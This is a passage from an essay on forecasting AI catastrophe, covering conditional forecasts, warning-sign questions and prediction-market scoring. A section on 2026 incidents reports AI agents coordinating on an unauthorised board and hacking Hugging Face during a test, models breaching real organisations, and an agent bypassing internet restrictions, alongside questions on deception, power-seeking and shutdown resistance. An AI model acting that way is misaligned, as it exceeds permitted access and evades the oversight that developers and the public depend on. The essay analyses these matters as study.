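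Small samples make this order unreliable. In the question about locking people out, one superforecaster gave the event only a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise her probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The question removed 25% of her uncertainty. Without her, the average reduction for that question would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues chose averages because one unusual answer among eight may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is reasonable, but the answer may also be peculiar to her.

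The main comparison depends less on that one answer. Without it, the average for interview questions due by 2030 drops from about 1.2% to about 0.8%, still several times the platform questions' average of roughly 0.1%. But within each group of raters, no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant. The study therefore gives some support to the method but very little to any particular indicator.

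The same answer can also move people in opposite directions. If no aligned general AI existed by 2070, the concerned experts would on average raise their probability of extinction by about half, presumably because they would expect unaligned systems to exist instead. The superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth, perhaps because they thought a world without aligned general AI would probably have no general AI at all.

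### Forecasts about imaginary worlds

These results all depend on conditional forecasts, and it isn't clear how good people are at making them. McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters often struggled to make theirs consistent. For example, someone might put the risk of extinction at 1%, give an indicator a 30% chance of occurring, and say that its occurrence would raise the risk to 5%. That implies at least a 1.5% chance of extinction ($0.3 \times 5\%$), which is more than the original 1%. The survey software detected such answers and prompted people to revise them, but making forecasts consistent doesn't ensure that they are accurate.

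A conditional forecast can also reflect either an event's effects alone or everything the event would imply about the world. Suppose a forecaster has to assume that the US government will require safety tests for AI by 2030. The tests might reduce the risk, but something alarming may well have happened before Congress passed such a law, so she might reasonably become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues discuss this problem in their study of indicators, where most participants seem to have considered everything an event would imply. An indicator that raises people's forecasts is therefore not necessarily something they would want to prevent.

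People may also picture different events when they read the same words. If the question is whether an AI system will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines a laboratory demonstration that barely satisfies the criteria. Their conditional forecasts then differ partly because they are assuming different events.

### Trying to close a gap of twenty points

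Rosenberg and colleagues used indicators to investigate a disagreement. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view before they looked for indicators together. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers collected forecasts that took ten minutes each on 33 of these, and forecasts that took about an hour each on four questions.

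This discussion changed the forecasts very little. The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of that change came from events outside the discussion. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said regulators and the public were taking AI more seriously than before. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments well.

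The researchers then looked for a question whose answer would bring the two groups closer. The top candidate was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could acquire resources, avoid being switched off, and work out how to copy themselves without help. To see how much this would help, they ranked all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The middle pair was a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

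| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The study combines their two probabilities of a yes into a compromise of about 22%. The expected gap after the answer is then $0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2$, or just under 21.7 points, about one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement with logarithms, which gives a reduction of 5.35%. By either measure, one of the best questions from two months of work should close about a twentieth of the gap.

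A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake's view would hardly change. They would move closer only after a no, which would make Yael slightly less worried. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but saw only a 1% chance of a yes. Some concerned participants said a yes would reassure them, because it would mean evaluators had found the ability in time.

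By her own figures, Yael's forecast after the answer will average $0.315 \times 30.5\% + 0.685 \times 19.4\%$, or 22.9%, which is where she started. This must be true of anyone whose forecasts are consistent, because someone who expects to become less worried should already be less worried. The expected gap shrinks only because the calculation uses the compromise 22% chance of a yes instead of her 31.5%. If she and Blake had agreed on that chance, they could not have expected the answer to narrow the gap.

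The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues in its summary of the project that if a single question could be expected to remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The 5% figure is therefore less of a failure than it looks. A large gap may come from many small differences, or from differences in outlook that no event before 2030 will settle. The sceptics, for instance, tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others.

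### Waiting for other people to change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how informative each question would be to each individual participant. For at least half the participants in each group, at least one question due by 2030 would remove more than 5% of their uncertainty. The median sceptic's best question would remove 9.5%. For a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%, a question that removes about 5% is as informative as one with a 20% chance of cutting her forecast to about 6% and an 80% chance of raising it to about 30%. But different people had different best questions, so no single question due by 2030 did nearly as well for a whole group.

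For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. For the median sceptic, it was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the median concerned participant, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their estimates of the risk had halved.

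These questions are easy to resolve, since someone only has to ask the researchers. They could also be useful, because if five careful researchers became much less worried, they would probably have learned something, which Rosenberg and colleagues consider more likely than simple deference. But using these questions as proxies leaves the researchers with the difficult job of finding evidence, and if they are also waiting to see what their colleagues think, nobody is looking at the AI systems. A planner who adopted one of these questions would still have to find out what changed the researchers' minds.

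### Informative proxies are often late or terrible

The superforecasters' most informative question would, in expectation, reduce the average rater's uncertainty by only 6.34%. For it to resolve "yes", AI must kill more than a million people, and a panel of experts must then judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of something similar. A "yes" would therefore come too late for people to act before the disaster.

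The formula does not penalise this, because the score does not depend on when an answer arrives or whether anyone can still use it. An indicator scores 100% only if it settles whether the catastrophe will happen, and it would score the same whether it did so a day or twenty years beforehand. If the point of no return comes before the million deaths, the question still scores 6.34% but is useless for prevention. Someone who wanted warnings would have to count only information due to arrive while people can still change the outcome.

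The concerned experts expected questions due by 2030 to remove an average of 0.63% of their uncertainty, compared with 5.9% for later ones, so for them the problem is more one of delay. This difference was one of the study's more reliable results (p = .043) and held when any one question or respondent was removed. The superforecasters rated earlier and later questions as about equally informative. The concerned experts' two most informative questions resolve in 2070, and would not be easy to settle even then because both depend partly on what experts think about alignment at that time.

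The early questions that are easiest to check were especially uninformative for Rosenberg and colleagues' participants. Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before companies deploy them. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and AI risk, and did not find 4% very surprising. For the concerned group, a question about explosive growth, meaning more than 15% in a single year, was more informative than any question due by 2030, but it ran until 2070.

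Early answers are so uninformative partly because a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will ever raise it above 1%, since $0.1 \times 1\%$ already accounts for all of her 0.1%. Only something she considers unlikely could therefore raise her forecast a lot. For example, the median sceptic would raise her forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but she gave this only about a one in 400 chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and recommend looking at them separately, because they would matter a great deal if they happened but score badly because they probably won't.

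The interviews may also have made the problem look worse than it is. McCaslin and colleagues noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, improbable events over milder, more likely ones. They suspect their technique encouraged this, because it asked for events that would change a forecast "a lot" and set the minimum probability at only 10%.

Some indicators don't require anyone to die. The average for the question about a million deaths depended heavily on one strong opinion, and when the researchers repeatedly resampled the superforecasters' answers, that question beat its rivals 67% of the time. The question about developers trying to disable a power-seeking system beat its rivals 87% of the time. The superforecasters agreed most about the value of the question on extinction-level pathogens, which requires only that a panel of experts consider such pathogens feasible. Resolving either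 of these last two questions would remove only about 1.5% of an average superforecaster's uncertainty, but people might still have time to respond.

### Several weak signs together

Forecasters could combine several early, harmless signs of danger instead of relying on one, much as doctors diagnose illnesses from several symptoms that would mean little separately.

A forecaster could track ten signs like the mild one in the earlier table. Each is 50% likely, would move a 10% forecast to 12% if it happened and 8% if it did not, and removes 0.7% of the uncertainty. If the ten signs are independent of one another, both in worlds where the catastrophe is coming and in worlds where it isn't, together they remove about 6.7%, nearly ten times as much as one. The forecast would rise to about 46% if all ten happened and fall to about 1% if none did.

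But if the ten signs always happen together, the last nine add nothing, and the total stays at 0.7%. Real indicators will fall between these extremes. Many signs of danger from AI result from AI systems becoming more capable, so they will tend to appear together whether or not a catastrophe is coming. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute says METR is more likely to find evidence of power-seeking in a world where AI can write and deploy new AI systems. The institute admits that it does not know how strongly its indicators are related, so it cannot say how participants would react in 2030 if several of them occurred at once.

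McCaslin and colleagues tested one combination of four of the superforecasters' most informative questions, which concerned people being locked out of important parts of life, cheap extinction-level pathogens, a power-seeking system that developers try to disable, and a million deaths. Each question can resolve yes or no, so there are 16 possible sets of answers. Seven superforecasters gave the probability of each set and their forecast of extinction if it came true. Their average starting forecast of extinction was 0.94%. It would rise to about 10% (10.7 times as high) if all four events happened, and fall to a little under 0.3% (about 0.3 times as high) if none did.

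So the combination is informative even when nothing happens, which matters because that is the outcome sceptics mostly expect. It only partly supports the reply, because one of the four indicators is a million deaths. Somebody would have to repeat the exercise without the disaster indicators to find out whether early, harmless signs could be as informative by themselves.

The survey also showed how unstable such forecasts can be. Between the main survey in July 2023 and this one in early 2024, two of the seven superforecasters substantially changed their forecasts of extinction, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers think recent events or the exercise of working through the scenarios may have been responsible. That forecaster's increase, made without any of the four events happening, was larger than the average factor of 2.4 by which the power-seeking question, among the best indicators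 in the study, would have raised the superforecasters' forecasts.

A question writer can also put the combination into the question itself. In the interviews, experts often joined conditions from different subjects, usually with "and", as in the question about high spending on AI, difficult alignment and inattentive politicians. High spending alone could accompany either a safe future or a dangerous one, but it looks much worse together with the other two conditions. But each added condition makes a yes less likely and a no harder to interpret, because a no could mean that politicians had started to pay attention or that investors had lost interest in AI.

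Asking about each combination separately avoids that, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four indicators have 16 possible sets of answers, and ten have 1,024. No forecaster will give careful conditional forecasts for all 1,024, so anyone who wants to use ten weak signs will have to make assumptions about how they are related. As the example of the ten mild signs shows, those assumptions can change the strength of the combined evidence nearly tenfold.

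## What happens when a proxy comes true

Forecasters chose most of these warning signs in 2022 and 2023, when the events were still hypothetical. Some may now have happened. The incidents of 2026 therefore test the questions as well as the forecasts, because someone has to decide whether they fit wording that is several years old.

### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably a swarm of its own AI agents and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability.

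After an investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from Mythos 5, one of the models, ran on 15 systems. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run bypassed a restriction on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent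 bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These incidents were serious but much smaller than the disasters in some of the old questions. One question from Rosenberg and colleagues was whether an AI system would cause more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days, and there is no sign that any of these incidents came close to either threshold.

### Deceptive behaviour

McCaslin and colleagues had a question about whether an AI system would behave deceptively by 2030. Any one of three things is enough for a yes:

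- A system from one of the top three AI labs does something its designers did not intend, and an inquiry by the company, a government or an independent regulator reports that it acted, or may have acted, deceptively towards its developers or deployers. Concealment counts, even if it is passive.
- A system from one of those labs does at least $10,000 of unintended damage, and a panel of experts concludes that it was hiding its plans from people or deceiving them about those plans.
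- A top lab publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems engaged in "deceptive" behaviour, "intentional misrepresentation" of its goals, or something equivalent.

OpenAI arguably met the third condition in September 2024, a month after the question became public. The system card for its o1-preview model reported that an automated monitor had flagged about 0.8% of the model's answers as deceptive. The expert behind the question had described something quite different, in which an AI system does something bad after deployment and an analysis then shows that it wasn't a mistake. Even the researchers' one-line summary of the question mentions "a costly incident", but the third condition doesn't require any cost.

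The attack on Hugging Face is much closer to the expert's idea. OpenAI did not intend it and did investigate it, and an unauthorised message board looks like passive concealment. People could still dispute whether the agents were hiding the board or OpenAI hadn't noticed it. METR's report would not settle the first condition by itself, because METR is neither the company nor a regulator. The second condition requires both costs above $10,000 and a ruling from a panel of experts. Cleaning up after 700 intruders probably cost more than that, but no panel seems to have ruled.

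### Power-seeking behaviour

The same researchers' question on power-seeking runs until 2050. For it to resolve positively, an AI system that cost at least $5 million to develop must first independently do one of several things, such as take control of a bank account, manipulate people into acting for it, evade its developers' attempts to restrain it, or hack. Its developers must then try to disable or destroy it.

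The July attack was clearly hacking, and OpenAI's models presumably cost far more than $5 million. The agents also arguably acted by themselves. They were taking a hacking test, but the test did not call for an attack on Hugging Face.

It is less clear whether OpenAI tried to "disable or destroy" an AI system. Containing the running agents probably counts if the system was that group of agents, but probably not if it was the underlying model, which OpenAI could continue to use. The September incident fits that description a little better, because the agent bypassed a restriction and OpenAI stopped the training run. OpenAI also said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, but a pause is not obviously an attempt to disable them.

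The Manifold version of this question has a slightly different headline, about whether an AI system will be shut down "due to" power-seeking. The original criteria require only that the developers act *after* the behaviour. If a company shut down a model after such behaviour but for some other reason, the question could resolve yes under the criteria, even though the headline suggests it should resolve no.

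Rosenberg and colleagues used almost the same criteria, but with a minimum cost of $10 million and a deadline of 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 30% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 5%. If either incident counts, the criteria were met more than three years before the deadline.

### Dangerous abilities and escaped models

The conditions in the question about METR are harder to meet. METR or a similar organisation must establish that leading AI models can acquire resources, resist shutdown, and make workable plans to copy themselves. The evidence must come from real conditions or from tests that closely resemble them. If several organisations disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe.

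METR's earlier finding is probably the strongest evidence for a yes, but it established only that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. The July attack might show that agents can acquire resources, since they got into another company's systems, but this is open to dispute. Their ability to copy themselves or resist a shutdown remains unproven. Nothing in the main findings suggests that they copied themselves, and although OpenAI took about a week to identify them, escaping notice is different from resisting a shutdown.

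A looser Manifold question, *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?*, resolves yes if a major AI that was not trained to cause harm causes or attempts significant harm and the public finds out. Its creator promised to interpret "attempts" liberally, so that a chatbot advising people not to install security updates would count. Traders put the chance at 89% in mid-2025. The July attack seems to qualify easily, unless someone argues that a model trained to hack was trained to cause harm.

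By contrast, Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* is about an AI system spreading across the open internet like a computer virus before 2030. To count, the system must infect at least 50 devices, including at least 10 that don't belong to its main owner, and permanently dormant copies are excluded. The package from Mythos 5 would not qualify, because it ran on only 15 systems and was software from the model rather than a copy of it.

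Manifold's question *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* resolves yes only if the damage exceeds $100 million during 2026. According to a note on the page, an AI wrote the question's description. Traders gave a yes resolution a 25% chance in May. The July attack fits the description of an AI system that evades oversight and behaves harmfully, so the answer may depend on the amount of damage.

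None of these questions seems to have a formal answer yet. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute posted four of its questions on Manifold and Metaculus, including the one on power-seeking but not the one on deception. The deception question, which perhaps has the strongest case for a yes answer, therefore has no platform administrator to rule on it.

### Whether people updated as they had said

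McCaslin and colleagues' superforecasters expected, on average, that a yes on deception would multiply their estimated probability of extinction by 3.2, and that a yes on power-seeking would multiply it by 2.4. The concerned experts expected factors of only 1.1 and 1.4. The superforecasters' two factors shouldn't be multiplied into a nearly eightfold increase, because the July attack may be the reason for both yes answers, and multiplying would then count the same evidence twice.

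No follow-up survey seems to show what they actually did. The institute's 2026 survey on AI timelines can't show this, because it took place in April and May, before the attack, and dealt mainly with when AGI will arrive.

The little evidence available comes from 2023 and isn't encouraging. The concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project often said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts. Yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project, one from 60% to 30%, partly because governments and the public were paying more attention.

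People's stated updates also depended on how long they thought about the question. The researchers asked twice how likely catastrophe would be if two AI disasters happened in close succession, the second larger than the first. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question, their median forecast was 37%, well above their starting point. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, below their starting point. Even with the extra time, one person said 90% and another said 6%.

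Someone who doesn't update after a yes has not necessarily broken her word. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and says that a yes on some indicator would raise it to 3%. She thinks four out of five possible yeses would be technicalities that left her at 1%, and that the fifth would be alarming enough to take her to 11%. Her 3% is the average of these:

$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 11\% = 3\%.$$

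If the question resolves yes on a technicality, a superforecaster should stay at 1%. But this is also a convenient excuse for not updating, since almost any real event will look less dramatic than the one she imagined. She could guard against that by writing down in advance the mildest event that would count as a yes and what she would believe if it happened. After the July attack, a superforecaster who had expected the yes to be a technicality should probably update at least somewhat, because hundreds of agents joining an unauthorised attack is not a mild case.

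### What a good record on short questions shows

If forecasters who did well on short-run questions also tended to agree about long-run risk, there would be less need to wait for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for this pattern in its 2022 tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

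The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
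| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

They overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost much less by 2024 than it did, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture over 30 times as much as they actually did.

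The experts look much better on AI. The four results are hardly independent, since they all reflect language models improving faster than people expected. If they amount to one surprise, they favour the experts by something more like 2 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results are independent.

The tournament's AI experts were also more worried about extinction from AI than its superforecasters, but the results don't show that more worried people had better judgement. Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, including AI risk, and none was statistically significant. The two groups were also about equally accurate overall.

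The accuracy scores cover hydrogen and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so this comparison is not quite the most relevant one here. Accuracy on the AI questions alone might be related to AI risk estimates, but that would be difficult to tell from only a handful of closely related results. The experts' better forecasts are some evidence for their view of how fast AI improves, but much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI will kill people, which is what the two groups mostly disagree about. Many of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study already expected very powerful AI by 2100.

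Another reason not to rely too heavily on these records is that many of the questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen. Forecasters can do well on such questions by expecting little to change, which may be the wrong habit for a question about a sudden catastrophe. The mix of questions also partly explains why individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast did better than most individuals but still didn't beat the trend rule.

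### A yes that nobody meant

Resolution criteria can go wrong even on simple subjects. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power, which counts him as out if he is "prevented from fulfilling his duties". If he missed an important meeting because he was stuck in a lift for half an hour, that wording could count him as out. Thousands of markets resolve every month, so a few will probably depend on a technicality this trivial.

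Adding alternative conditions makes an accidental yes more likely. If each of the three conditions in the deception question independently had a 10% chance of being satisfied by something harmless, the chance of an accidental yes would be $1-0.9^3$, or about 27%. Question writers add alternatives because a single condition would miss many of the events they care about, but the o1-preview report illustrates the risk of doing so.

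The July attack seems to be more than an accidental yes to the power-seeking question. The agents were mostly trying to understand a test, not to gain power, but attacking a company for that purpose is more or less what the usual argument about power-seeking predicts.

### Developers who aim at the measure

A measure becomes less useful when people start trying to improve it directly, which economists call Goodhart's law. Benchmarks are especially prone to this problem because developers use them to compare and advertise their models.

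Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best AI system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the model then solved the last problem no AI had solved and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The problems had changed in the meantime. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. These changes explain little of the rise in scores. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a system that scored 5% would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

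It is harder to know how much of the rise came from developers targeting the benchmark. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, which is a reason for some caution. The evidence of contamination is clearer for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit in which OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Still, training on very hard mathematics probably makes a system better at it, so most of the gain on FrontierMath is likely to be real.

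A real gain in mathematics may not be the gain a forecaster wanted to measure. In July 2025, someone might reasonably have expected a system that could solve 90% of Tier 4 to be close to replacing AI researchers. In the month that Astra exceeded 90%, Anthropic judged that its own new model was far from able to replace its scientists and engineers. The comparison is rough because these are different models. Saturation also prevents the test from measuring further progress, because a system much better at mathematics than Astra would get almost the same score.

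By contrast, developers have an incentive not to find signs of danger. Two of the deception question's three conditions can depend on what a company says about its own model. A company could avoid a yes resolution by describing the behaviour as "unexpected" instead of "deceptive", or by not looking hard for it. It could avoid a yes on power-seeking by restricting a model without disabling it. So the questions partly measure how candid companies are. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, but a third company that disclosed none might have safer models or might just be less open.

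### Criteria that drift from their target

Exact criteria can also become outdated as the world changes. McCaslin and colleagues ask whether the world will lack aligned general AI in 2070. To count as general, an AI system must, among other things, score at least 75% on each of MMLU's 57 exams. But in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues found errors in more than half of the virology questions they checked. A system that knew virology perfectly might therefore fail the virology exam, and the forecasting question could resolve yes because of a bad answer key. The superforecasters expected a yes to be mildly reassuring, but they would have no reason to find this one reassuring.

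The best-known example is probably Metaculus' question on when the first "weakly general AI" will be announced. A single system has to do four things:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest that no longer runs.
- Score at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to.
- Do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers.
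- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all its rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, from about 1,800 forecasters, was 23 August 2028. It had moved later over the previous year, while AI went from failing nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 to solving nearly all of it. Anyone who used that date to measure AI progress would conclude that progress had been disappointing.

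The SAT condition shows why this would be a mistake. A system that can solve research-level mathematics can surely do SAT problems, but companies train their models on enormous amounts of text, which probably includes more than ten SAT papers. They have little reason to train a special model without those papers, or to spend money on an Atari game from 1984 or a revived Turing test. Because all four conditions have to hold, even small obstacles to each one make meeting them all much less likely. If a capable system had an independent 80% chance of meeting each condition in an acceptable form, its chance of meeting all four would be only $0.8^4$, or 41%.

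The median can move later even if nobody becomes less optimistic about AI. Suppose that in July 2025 a forecaster is unsure why the question is still open. She thinks there is a 70% chance that AI isn't good enough yet, and if so, the question has a 70% chance of resolving each year. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the criteria are the obstacle, and if so, the yearly chance is only 20%. Her median date is about ten months away, in May 2026.

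A year later, the question is still open. Her probability that the criteria are the obstacle rises to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 53\%.$$

Her median is now October 2027, about 15 months away. It has moved by 17 months, of which 12 come from a year passing without an answer and five from her growing suspicion of the criteria, so none of the change comes from bad news about AI.

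The median alone isn't enough to divide up the real shift on Metaculus this way, because forecasters don't say which obstacle they have in mind. Most of the remaining wait until 2028 probably has more to do with the criteria than with AI's general ability, though the Atari game and a long Turing test may still be difficult. The criteria may well explain part of the past year's shift too, but so could the passage of time. Metaculus could find out by asking the same forecasters when a system will be able to do all four things and when the question will resolve.

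Metaculus has a stricter question about the first "general AI system", with a median forecast of October 2032. One of its conditions is that the system can direct a robot to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari. That is a reasonable test of general ability, but an AI system could take over a power grid without being able to pass it. A planner who used this date to estimate when AI could become dangerous might therefore expect the danger too late.

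## Rewarding forecasts that may never be settled

Forecasting platforms reward accuracy after a question resolves. If the question is whether AI will kill everyone, people who correctly predict yes can't receive points or winnings, because everyone will be dead. Platforms have posed many such questions anyway, and well over a thousand people have answered the most popular one.

### What the platforms have asked

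The most active of these questions on Metaculus, jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), covers extinction from any cause. Others cover disasters with survivors. Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) asks about a fall within any five-year period, and Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) includes a question on how deadly an AI catastrophe would be if one occurred. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) asks when the last human would die.

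Two newer Metaculus questions came from McCaslin and colleagues' study of indicators. *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* is about AI locking people out of things like their assets, elections and housing. *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) is about whether the policy response would be insufficient.

| Metaculus question | Opened | Due | Forecasters | Forecast |
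|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will humans go extinct before 2100? | 2017 | 2100 | about 1,800 | 1% |
| Will the population fall by at least 10% within five years, by 2100? | 2018 | 2100 | 398 | 35% |
| If an AI catastrophe occurs, will it cut the population by at least 95%? | 2019 | 2101 | 241 | 45% |
| If AI causes extinction before 2300, when will the last human die? | 2022 | 2300 | 66 | March 2046 |
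| If AI kills over a million people before 2050, will the response be insufficient? | 2024 | 2050 | 22 | 69% |
| Will AI cause "administrative disempowerment" before 2030? | 2024 | 2030 | 16 | 7.9% |

Survivors could settle most of these questions, since even a 95% fall in population would leave about 400 million people. But the only one with "disempowerment" in its title, Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, isn't about humanity losing control of its future. A trader who commented on it thought most people would take "administrative disempowerment" to mean something more like AI taking over a national government.

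None of the 66 forecasters on the question about the last human can ever be rewarded for getting the date right. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to receive a score. If it doesn't, Metaculus will presumably annul the question, as it does with conditional questions whose condition fails.

The forecasts also disagree with one another. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* compared Metaculus' forecast at the time, a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2100, with the 12.16% chance of a population fall of more than 95% implied by the Ragnarök questions. On another question, forecasters gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million. Multiplying 12.16% by 22% gives a 2.7% chance of extinction, about nine times the direct forecast. The different dates and groups of forecasters behind these figures probably don't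 explain a gap this large.

Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* is a set of eight linked questions about whether AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive at some point this century. Traders put the chance at 45% if developers shut down an AI system for seeking power before 2050 and 13% if they don't, so the overall chance must lie between 13% and 45%. They also put the chance at 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall chance must also lie between 5% and 13%. Both can be true only if the overall chance is exactly 13%, which requires no chance of such a shutdown and certainty that revenue will keep doubling. Only two people had traded, for a total of about 230 mana, Manifold's play money, so nobody had much reason to correct the prices.

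### What the rules provide for

Metaculus requires a question to have a clear way to resolve both yes and no. Taken literally, this rule would exclude its own question on human extinction, which resolves no if even one person is alive but has no practical way to resolve yes.

*Long list of AI questions* describes Manifold's attitude as "anything goes", whereas Metaculus wants questions to be explicit and rigorous. Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* originally had criteria only for resolving no. When a trader pointed this out, a user called jack, apparently the question's creator, replied that he intended to resolve it yes if no humans were alive but couldn't promise to do so.

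Some writers avoid the problem by asking only about futures with survivors. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* resolves to "N/A" (not applicable) if everyone is dead. Another Manifold market, *If humanity survives to 2100*, resolves according to a poll of experts, possibly including superintelligences, that its creator plans to hold in 2100. They will be asked what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction or something worse before 2075. The market's forecast stood at 38%, with 17 traders. Traders can be rewarded for predicting the poll correctly, but the poll will measure only what survivors think in hindsight.

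### A share that pays when nobody can spend it

In a prediction market, a "yes" share pays, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks an ordinary event has a 20% chance should buy the share if it costs less than 20 cents and sell if it costs more. If enough people trade this way, the price roughly reflects how likely they think the event is.

Suppose the event is human extinction, and the same trader sells a yes share for 15 cents, which is less than her 20% belief seems to justify. If humanity survives, she keeps the 15 cents and owes nothing. If humanity goes extinct, she owes a dollar that nobody can collect. She therefore gains in every future where money is useful, and would still gain if she sold at 1 cent. So would someone who thought the risk was 90%. If everyone reasoned this way, the price would fall towards zero whatever people believed.

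*Probability of AI-caused disaster* also argues that traders have a reason to bet on no, because a bet on yes can never win.

Replacing money with points doesn't help. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is $p$ and reports $q$. Under a logarithmic rule she would normally expect to score

$$p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

which is highest when $q = p$. If nobody receives a score after extinction, the first term disappears. What remains is highest when $q$ is zero, whatever she believes. A comment that appears in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* recommends exactly this strategy for the Metaculus extinction question, although the commenter described it as partly a joke.

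Yes bettors could still profit in a few cases. Jack pointed out that his market could pay them if everyone had been uploaded to computers, because its definition of a human is biological. A trader could also buy yes shares at 5 cents and sell them at 10 after alarming news, so the price might rise and fall with people's fears even if its level meant nothing.

Prices on Manifold don't actually fall to zero. Jack defended 14% for extinction before 2030. Since mana is play money, many people probably trade to express an opinion, and a commenter on *AI Doom Markets* called such markets "mana-weighted polls". That description is fair, and a poll can still be useful. But unlike in an ordinary poll, the people with the most mana have the most influence, and they may have won it by predicting elections. Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability,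 but that record can never include an extinction market that resolved yes.

### Locking up money until 2100

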